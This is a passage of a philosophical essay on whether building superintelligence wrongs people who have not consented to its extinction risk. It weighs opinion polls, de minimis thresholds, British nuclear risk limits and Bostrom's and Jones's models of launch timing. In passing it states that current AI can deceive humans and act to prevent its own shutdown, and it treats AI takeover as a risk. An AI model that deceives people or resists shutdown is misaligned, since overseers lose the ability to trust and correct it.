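Some philosophers think that refusals can be overridden. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue this about solar geoengineering, which critics say nobody should pursue without the consent of states and their citizens. They base their argument on the worsening climate and slow action against it. To make a similar argument for AI, a developer would need to point to a comparable emergency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That condition might count as such an emergency, but surgeons still need consent from patients who are conscious.

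### Deciding together

A community might instead consent as a group. Defenders of collective consent can give up each person's veto and let people's influence depend on how much they stand to lose. If a new road would destroy one household's home and save each of a thousand drivers a minute, the household should have more say than any single driver. This helps less with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. Everyone would have a strong and roughly equal claim to influence, so the result would look rather like an ordinary vote of the whole world.

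Wong mentions group consent only briefly and calls its justification controversial. He is more interested in why people assume that consent must be explicit. He traces the assumption to participatory democracy, in which decisions are legitimate if the people subject to them helped make them. Supporters of representative democracy may require less participation. Wong describes a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if the institutions making them are legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights.

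No institution with authority over AI development meets that standard today. If one did, its approval would still differ from consent. Somebody who votes against a dam and loses has not agreed to live below it, though she may have less to complain about than if nobody had asked her. So a fair vote seems to bear more on premise 4, that nothing else justifies the risk, than on premise 3. The requirement that institutions respect moral rights also matters, because a majority can't make it acceptable to play Russian roulette with a minority's lives just by outvoting them.

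Häggström takes a similar view. He thinks the medical idea of informed consent fits large engineering projects poorly, but he denies that this entitles AI companies to go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent". Getting that consent would take elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. He does not say whose elections would count, and if only Americans voted, most of the people at risk would still have no say.

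AI has become more prominent in American politics since then. A few days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* on a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But even if the issue influences some votes for Congress, that is much less than the public deciding whether superintelligent AI should be built.

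### What people say when asked

The research firm Bryson Gillette conducted the most detailed survey on the question for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition close to that of superintelligence. They also read that some companies intend to build it, that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

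Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. The rest first wanted confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% gave ambiguous answers.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises support for the status quo as only 5%, the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Normal business processes seem to describe the status quo at least as well, so 16% is a fairer figure. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts people who were unsure or happy with business as usual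 as opponents.

Some respondents seem to have misread the questions. When asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 23% rated the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few may have meant it, but others probably took "bad" to describe extinction rather than the reason.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, the answers depended heavily on the options offered. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. But when the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, they chose the standards by 66% to 21%. The survey also asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 82% agreed. That question was easy to agree with because it did not mention any benefit respondents might have to give up or wait for.

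Several other American polls in the autumn of 2026 found worry about AI but less support for stopping it. They include CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Surveys outside the West are mostly about AI in general. Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries.

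| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
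| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Pace of AI development | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Americans | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC in Fortune, October 2026 | Americans | Speed of AI development | 64% say it is too fast |
| Study in Mousicos, October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |
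| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries, 28,333 of them outside the US | Growing use of AI | More concerned than excited: US 50%, Brazil 48%, India 19%, South Korea 16% |
| Public First in Zhang and Johnson, 2026 | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third include AI development |

The low figures for India and South Korea make it risky to assume that the rest of the world shares American opinion. They do not show enthusiasm, though, because no country had even a plurality who said they were mainly excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, and reports that 59% of respondents worldwide thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said the products made them nervous. People can like a translation app and still be horrified by superintelligence,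 so none of these results shows what most Indonesians or Nigerians would say about building it.

### Why a poll is not consent

A poll would not amount to consent even if 90% of respondents wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. The 2,000 Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey told a research firm their opinions without giving OpenAI permission to do anything, and they had no authority to give permission for people outside the survey.

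They were also not especially well informed. Slightly under half correctly judged whether current AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. If a doctor found that half of her patients did not understand a drug's known side effects, she would have to explain the side effects again before relying on the patients' signed consent.

Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. In medicine, a refusal counts even when the patient knows too little to give valid consent. A surgeon may not operate on a man who refuses an operation he misunderstands. If most Americans oppose building superintelligence without proof that it is safe, a developer can't reasonably claim that they have accepted it, even if many of them don't understand AI well.

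People who expect something to happen may look as though they accept it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, four times the share who were content with how development was going. Many respondents seem resigned to a future they would not choose.

### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025, shortly after that survey, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's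 former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The second condition is unusual because it implies that companies should not build superintelligence without public support even if scientists agree that it is safe. Some signatories pay little attention to this condition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Such measures would not satisfy the 30% of Americans who never want superhuman AI developed.

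The statement leaves "buy-in" undefined. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a treaty, and it might apply to one country or to all of them. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* paraphrases the condition as "broad public consent", but buy-in sounds weaker than consent, because an advertising campaign might produce strong support for a technology even if no one had the power to refuse it.

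Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said at the launch that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked, and that humanity found it unacceptable. His first claim is fair, but the institute had polled only 2,000 Americans. The signatures are stronger evidence than the poll, but only about the people who signed, who are fewer than one person in 100,000. They have publicly refused, so nobody can presume that they consent.

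### What a rational person would accept

Developers might argue that they don't need actual consent because any rational person who understood what AI could do for them would accept the risk. Doctors rely on something like this hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. They may presume she would agree because most people would and because they can't ask her. But most people alive can be asked, and survey respondents in the United States have mainly said no or not yet.

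Hypothetical consent also can't override an actual refusal. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that nearly everyone else would accept, and doctors must respect her decision if she is capable of making it. A developer could reply that the public refuses out of ignorance and would be more willing if better informed. The Bryson Gillette data are mixed on this. Among people who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 79% rated extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of those who scored lowest. But 46% of people who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, a larger share than among those with low scores.

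Rational people may not all give the same answer. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy parent of young children would reject. Wong argues more broadly, in the case of geoengineering, that large changes to the conditions of human life touch on what people think a good life is, and that reasonable people disagree about that. Any description of the rational person that produces a unanimous yes probably assumes that answer from the start.

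Wong also raises the possibility that hypothetical consent is redundant. If rational people would accept the risk of AI because its expected benefits are large enough, then the benefits are what might justify imposing it. Nobody has given permission, and a developer who relies on this argument concedes premise 3 and disputes premise 4.

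## The reply that the risk to each person is small

A driver does not ask his neighbours' permission before going to the shops, although he might kill one of them on the way. If AI developers expose each person to no more risk than that, it hardly matters that nobody has consented. Premise 4 of the charge then fails, because a risk that small needs no further justification.

Decker applies this reply to AI. His examples include driving, passing on the flu, and playing outside, where somebody might catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. He concludes that a remote chance of causing extinction isn't enough to wrong the whole world. Häggström, a critic of the industry, agrees about very small risks. He notes that crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He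 would also let his taxi driver try a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, which is far smaller than the risk he takes when he crosses a street.

The farmer, too, puts others at risk whenever she drives her tractor to market. When people allow one another to impose small risks, each gains much more in freedom than they lose in safety, so it is hard to see who could reasonably object.

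Decker goes further and says that anyone who argues about which numbers to believe has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. That doesn't follow, because someone who thinks promises are binding in themselves may still break one to save a life, but not to save ten minutes. McCarthy likewise defends a right against every risk, but lets the size of the risk affect how much good it takes to override that right.

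### Risks too small to count

Risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to count, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The corresponding moral view is that exposing people to a risk below some probability, perhaps one in a million, gives them no complaint. Such a threshold would explain why careful motorists wrong nobody and need not justify every trip.

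Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a risk just above it is barely worse than one just below. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and people tolerate that. A more serious problem is that a threshold doesn't account for the reason for the risk. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death from a stranger's drive in the country, but not the same chance from McCarthy's game of Russian roulette with a million-chamber gun.

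A threshold also ignores how many people face the risk. If GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, Häggström calculates, the expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

He calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The figure is an average across possible outcomes, so it doesn't predict how many people will die. If a factory's fumes gave each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 people would almost certainly die. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction also averages 8,000 deaths, but almost certainly nobody would die.

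Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but won't call the release impermissible on that basis alone, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. In such calculations, a large enough outcome can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. He compares them to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite.

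The problem gets worse if the calculation includes future generations. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humans settle other galaxies or upload their minds to computers, put the expected deaths in the trillions or higher even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Anyone who took those figures literally could not justify even everyday acts such as crossing a street.

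These doubts seem strong at a probability of 10⁻³⁰ but weaker at one in a million, a level of risk that safety regulators routinely deal with. A developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% cannot appeal to them, because 10% is not a tiny probability.

The 8,000 expected deaths also matter more to whether the release is permissible than to whether it wrongs the farmer. Her own chance of dying would be one in a million no matter how many other people shared the risk. If each person's complaint depends only on their own prospects, hers would be slight, and the reply is strongest here. A developer with good evidence of a total risk of one in a million, and a decent reason for imposing it, could plausibly deny that it wronged her, even if the expected deaths still gave it a strong reason to stop.

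### Why a large population does not dilute the risk

Some dangers, though not all, are small for each person because they are spread over many people. Driving is an example. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, which carry about 40 million vehicles, so each vehicle accounts on average for one death every 25,000 years. Britain has nearly 70 million people, so the average person's chance of being killed by a particular vehicle in a particular year is less than one in a trillion, although it is higher for people who live near the vehicle's usual route. If the population doubled and each vehicle killed no more people than before, each person's risk would halve.

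Extinction works differently because everybody dies together. In general,

per-person risk = chance of the catastrophe × share of people it kills

If the catastrophe kills everyone, each person's risk equals the chance of the catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, the farmer has a 10% chance of being killed, however many other people there are. If the catastrophe were instead an AI takeover that killed half of humanity, and she were as likely to die as anyone else, her risk would be 5%.

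The farmer's risk of "only 10%" is therefore already the risk to each person and should not be divided further. Multiplying it by the population gives the expected number of deaths.

### A comparison with nuclear power

Regulators have had to decide how much risk an industry may impose on the people around it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Britain, classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. Under ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the risk to a person living outside a site is unacceptable if accidents there have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing that person, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million.

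To compare these limits with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years, it helps to convert 10% into a yearly risk. If the risk is the same each year, and r stands for that yearly risk, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰. This has to equal 90%, so

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

That is about 105 times ONR's limit. The gap is about as large over a decade, since someone exposed to risk at the limit for ten years would have about a 0.1% chance of being killed, which is a hundredth of 10%.

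| Source of risk | Chance per year that a given person dies | Compared with ONR's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Top of ONR's broadly acceptable band | 1 in 1,000,000 | One hundredth |
| Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, if spread over ten years | 1 in 100,000 | One tenth |
| All traffic on Britain's roads | About 1 in 40,000 | About a quarter |
| ONR's limit for people outside a site | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
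| Hubinger's 10%, spread over ten years | About 1 in 95 | About 105 times |
| Paul Christiano's 10% for takeover within a year, if half of humanity died | 1 in 20 | 500 times |

By this standard, the reply succeeds for LeCun's figure but fails badly for Hubinger's. The difference is especially large for children. In rich countries, a ten-year-old has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from any cause in a given year, so an extra 1.05% would raise that risk about a hundredfold.

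ONR usually applies its limit to the most exposed person, such as someone who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site, and nearly everyone else faces less risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so everyone faces the same risk. ONR also sets a stricter limit, 1 in 100,000 a year, for accidents that could kill 100 people or more. LeCun's figure equals that limit if spread over ten years. Hubinger's is more than a thousand times higher, and extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as an accident that killed 100.

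Nuclear operators also may not freely impose any risk that falls below the limit. ONR writes that "tolerability does not mean acceptability". Operators must keep reducing the risk unless the money, time or trouble required would be grossly out of proportion to the gain in safety. For high risks, ONR's starting point is that an operator can refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times what the added safety is worth. The legal duty continues even in the broadly acceptable band, where inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements.

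The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, takes a similar approach. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical accidents, quoted HSE's view that people tolerate moderate risks in return for benefits, on the understanding that someone has assessed those risks properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them as knowledge improves. A developer who compares AI to an ordinary hazardous industry would have to accept those conditions too.

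HSE first drew up the three bands for nuclear power stations in 1992, but they now cover other industries too, which weakens the objection that rules for reactors don't suit software. The preface to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that the people consulted about this extension identified no area where the limits would cause difficulties. They presumably weren't considering superintelligence, but it is hard to see why a person should mind dying from radiation more than dying from AI.

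A more serious problem for the comparison is that nuclear regulation may be too strict. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticises an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" in Britain and says that the government, not individual regulators, should set the national standard for tolerable risk. The government accepted its recommendations, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) says that risks that would stop a licence application today may become acceptable.

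ONR's guidance is therefore changing. In a July consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed that inspectors should not seek further improvements when the yearly radiation dose to people off site is below 0.1 millisieverts, up from 0.02. The document lists no change to the 1 in 10,000 limit, but ONR intends to update its approach to risk again once a government panel has reported. The AI figure, a yearly risk of 1.05%, would still be about ten times the limit if Britain made the limit ten times looser, and slightly above it if Britain made it a hundred times looser.

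### Aaronson's 2%

Some people would accept much more risk than a nuclear regulator allows. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

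Häggström applies the 2% to AI development as a whole, which is broader than Aaronson's original question about a trade for knowledge. Some readers mistook the 2% for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race about as likely, or perhaps likelier, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

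Spread over ten years, 2% comes to about 0.2% a year, or 20 times ONR's limit. Aaronson's willingness to accept it therefore depends on how much he thinks people stand to gain, since the risk isn't trivial. He is free to accept a 2% chance of his own death in exchange for a theory of quantum gravity, but that doesn't show that the farmer, who might not care about quantum gravity at all, would accept the same risk.

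Häggström declines to give a Faust parameter of his own. He says only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He doesn't need a precise limit to conclude that the current risk exceeds it.

Another of Aaronson's arguments comes closer to the small-risk reply. He pointed out that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody. He asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. But a safety record is much less informative about a disaster that would happen only once than about toasters, which fail often enough for someone to count the injuries. A reactor can have a clean record just before its first meltdown. ONR notes that there is usually little historical experience of rare, severe accidents, which makes their risks harder to quantify.

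Aaronson has since become more worried. His *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He admits that he failed to see as far ahead as they did and says that the least he can do is update his views.

### Dividing the total

A developer may accept that the total risk is large but say that each of its own acts adds very little. A single release might carry a one-in-a-million risk, and a single company might contribute only a small share of the risk that all companies create together. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether it is legitimate to divide the total risk by release or by company.

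Dividing the risk by time plainly does not make it acceptable, because any risk, however large, would fall below a threshold if measured over a short enough period. A steady risk of 1.05% a year is about 1 in 35,000 a day, or 1 in 50 million a minute. If only the risk per minute counted, developers could stay far below the one-in-a-million threshold while running a 10% risk of killing everyone within a decade.

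People judge drivers one trip at a time. This is reasonable because a careful driver's lifetime of trips still adds very little to any stranger's chance of dying. Releases of AI models are different if their combined risk is one that nobody would accept. A company that plans a long series of models can fairly assess a minor update by itself, but it can't use the low risk of each model to show that the whole plan is safe.

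Nuclear regulation has a similar rule. ONR's limit covers the risk from accidents at the whole site, so an operator can't satisfy it by showing that each pump and valve separately stays below 1 in 10,000.

Dividing the risk among companies is more defensible, since each is a separate agent and can't control the others. ONR applies its limit site by site, so someone living beside two nuclear sites with different owners could face twice the limit without either owner exceeding it. But there are few frontier AI developers. If five companies contributed equally to a 1.05% yearly risk, each would impose about 0.21%, still 21 times ONR's limit. It would take about 105 companies with equal shares to bring each one down to the limit, and more than 10,000 to bring each down to one in a million.

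A company might instead count only the difference its own work makes. If rivals would build the same systems just as quickly without it, that difference could be one in a million, or nothing. The risk it adds would be small, but only because its rivals would impose the rest, and Parfit's two gunmen could each say the same about the man they shot. These differences need not add up to the total risk, so five companies could each truthfully report a negligible difference while the farmer faced a 10% chance of death.

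ONR faces a version of this problem when restricting work at one nuclear site would increase the risk at another. It may consider that increase when deciding what action to take, but not when judging whether the operator has done enough to reduce its own risk.

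## The reply from expected benefit

A developer may concede that the risk is large and still say it is worth taking, even for people who never agreed to it. Everyone alive today will die, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure most of the diseases that kill people. If building it improves each person's prospects, that benefit might justify the risk, and premise 4 of the charge would fail. The reply depends on a factual claim, that the gamble improves people's prospects, and a moral claim, that improving someone's prospects removes their complaint about the gamble.

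### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) defends the factual claim in detail. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months without an operation. The patient's chance of dying on any given day is small but rising. The operation might kill the patient, or it might give them many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the odds, on how much longer and better the patient would live, and on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available soon.

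The heart disease stands for ordinary mortality. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. Bostrom answers the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

He is right that the roulette comparison ignores what people lose if nobody builds superintelligence. But the surgery comparison is also incomplete. Unlike a surgeon, who operates on one sick person who has consented and can usually say how earlier patients fared, a developer would be operating for the first time, on eight billion people at once, most of whom are not ill.

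### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He counts only people already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching lengthens the average life when

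(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33%. That is higher than Amodei's 25% but lower than Christiano's even odds for the fastest trajectory. Bostrom also allows for better lives. If each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

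These limits are for an average person. The same calculation gives different answers for people with more or less time left.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Highest worthwhile risk if success adds 20 years | Highest worthwhile risk if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously ill | 5 | 80% | 99.6% |
| The sixty-year-old farmer | 30 | 40% | 97.9% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
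| The farmer's newborn grandson | 73 | 22% | 94.8% |

If success adds only 20 years, taking a 25% risk lengthens the farmer's expected life but shortens her grandson's. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts. He thinks that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

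He considers the view that a life is more or less full at about seventy and further years add little, which would push the date back a good deal. He rejects it because old people now tend to be ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. But someone who accepts it will think the farmer has little to gain and her grandson has nearly everything to lose.

With 1,400 years of life at stake, even a small chance of getting the treatment can raise a person's life expectancy. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and the farmer will live another thirty years if she survives but doesn't get the new medicine. Her life expectancy still rises if her chance of getting it, should she survive, is better than about 1 in 400. Few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying now for a one-in-400 chance of living for centuries, which is a reason to doubt that life expectancy is the right measure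 of what is good for her.

### How long to wait

Many people who object to what developers are doing would accept superintelligence once it is safer. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can wait for a better surgeon, and the rest of his paper is about how long people should wait for safer AI.

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction and that three years of safety work would halve it. Launching today gives each person an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. Waiting has a cost, because some people will die before the launch. With Bostrom's constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 7% of people would die in three years. Adding the years that people live while they wait, the average becomes

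40 × (1 − e^(−3/40)) + e^(−3/40) × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 2.9 + 1,169 ≈ 1,172

The delay therefore gains about 52 years per person. A developer who compares launching now only with never launching would miss this gain, because 1,120 years is already far more than 40. Waiting too long, however, lowers the average. If the risk kept halving every three years, a ten-year delay would cut it to about 2%, but 22% of people would have died in the meantime, leaving an average of about 1,078 years.

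Bostrom derives a formula for the best delay. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

A negative answer means that launching immediately is best. In the example, the best choice under the model is to wait 3.2 years and then launch, even though launching would still carry a 9.5% chance of killing everyone.

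In the model, the optimal delay is longest when safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. If there is no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, so launching immediately is optimal even at a risk of 95%.

Bostrom then changes how he values outcomes. With a 3% discount rate, each year counts slightly less than the one before, so the distant centuries that superintelligence might provide lose much of their value and there is less reason to hurry. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Risk aversion favours caution. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this by making additional years worth less to people who already have many.

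His formulas give these results for the example above:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 3.2 years | 9.5% |
| 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 8.5% |
| 3% discount rate, and life after launch is twice as good | 1.6 years | 13.9% |
| The same, with Bostrom's middle value for risk aversion | 2.7 years | 10.7% |

None of these assumptions favours launching at once, however large the benefits. Bostrom shows that even an infinitely valuable future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below a certain limit. In the example, the limit is about 10% without discounting and 19% with it, so a 20% risk is too high either way. The more valuable the future, the more it matters to be alive for it, and a short wait improves the odds of that. So when developers cite the enormous benefits of AI as a reason to hurry, Bostrom's model often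 does not support them.

The model also overstates the loss from a short delay. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year. The figures differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most deaths happen in old age. At the actual rate, a three-year wait in the example would raise the average to about 1,234 years instead of 1,172.

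Counting lives gives a simpler comparison. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the world has from all causes in fifteen months. Even if superintelligence could save everyone who would otherwise die during a delay, a fifteen-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one point.

In a more elaborate version, with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a system from any pause before its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. He thinks a pause of months or a few years would do the most good then, and that it can be worth hurrying to reach that point.

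Bostrom's advice supports fast development only if developers can slow down at the end, so a company that hurries without arranging to do so is following only part of it. He likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that any lead is now only a few months. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, and no agreement requires its rivals to wait.

### What the model leaves out

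Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It sets aside future generations and questions such as the moral status of digital minds. It also treats the launch date as if one person could set it, though nobody controls it and attempts to delay it could backfire. For example, a pause might push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. These are reasonable worries about a badly designed pause, but they don't show that a company's present pace is justified.

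In Bostrom's model, x covers only human extinction. He thinks some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the highest tolerable chance of building one could be above 97%, perhaps even 100%. Readers who discussed the paper online objected that survivors might be worse off than the dead, for instance if they lived in permanent servitude. Anyone who counts the loss of human control as a catastrophe will find the model's limits too high.

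One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the share of people who die, and objected that the same calculation would make it worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy on the model's assumptions. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched, and that the killing would leave people with extremely unequal fates. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it leaves a developer with a much weaker argument for launching. If an act can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be horrifying, raising life expectancy is not enough to justify it.

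Other readers complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's own wishes. People want long lives for themselves, but they also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and said he would not endorse a view that considers only the welfare of existing people, though it might be part of a better one. His paper does discuss concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because old people who care about their grandchildren want a later launch and young people who care about their grandparents want an earlier one.

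Even a modest concern for humanity's future changes the results. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the model, the best time to launch is then after nearly nine years, when the risk is 32%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, as one reader proposed, they could wait another thirteen years and launch when the risk is about 16%. The charge that developers wrong the living doesn't cover future people's interests, but the living can object that developers are gambling with a future they care about.

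Another criticism was that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He accepted that such progress would be a reason to wait longer. In the paper he imagines that people become confident that, within five years, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90%. It might then make sense to launch in fifty years, since most people could expect to live that long.

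Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is much harsher, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He calls the paper accelerationist, which fits its advice to hurry better than its advice to pause. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey supporting this, and Bostrom has none showing that people would take the gamble.

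An enthusiast might answer that people are confused about what they really want and would thank the developers later. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". That objection holds even if every number in Bostrom's paper is right. Häggström would settle for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

### Gambling for money

The economist Charles Jones considers benefits of a more ordinary kind. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes the central example. AI raises consumption 50-fold over forty years, which is growth of about 10% a year, and carries a 1% chance of ending the world in each of those years. Over the whole period, the chance of extinction is

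1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

Jones finds that people with "log" preferences, for whom every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, would accept this gamble. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how quickly well-being levels off as consumption rises, and it is 1 for log preferences. But Jones finds that when the coefficient is 2 or more, people in the model become very reluctant to trade survival for growth.

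This is because, with a coefficient of 2, well-being equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption gives people half of all the well-being they could ever gain from getting richer, and a 50-fold rise gives them 98% of it. Well-being therefore has a ceiling, and people who already live well are not far below it, so they would be risking their lives for very little. A very poor person might find the risk worth taking, but only if they expected a share of the growth.

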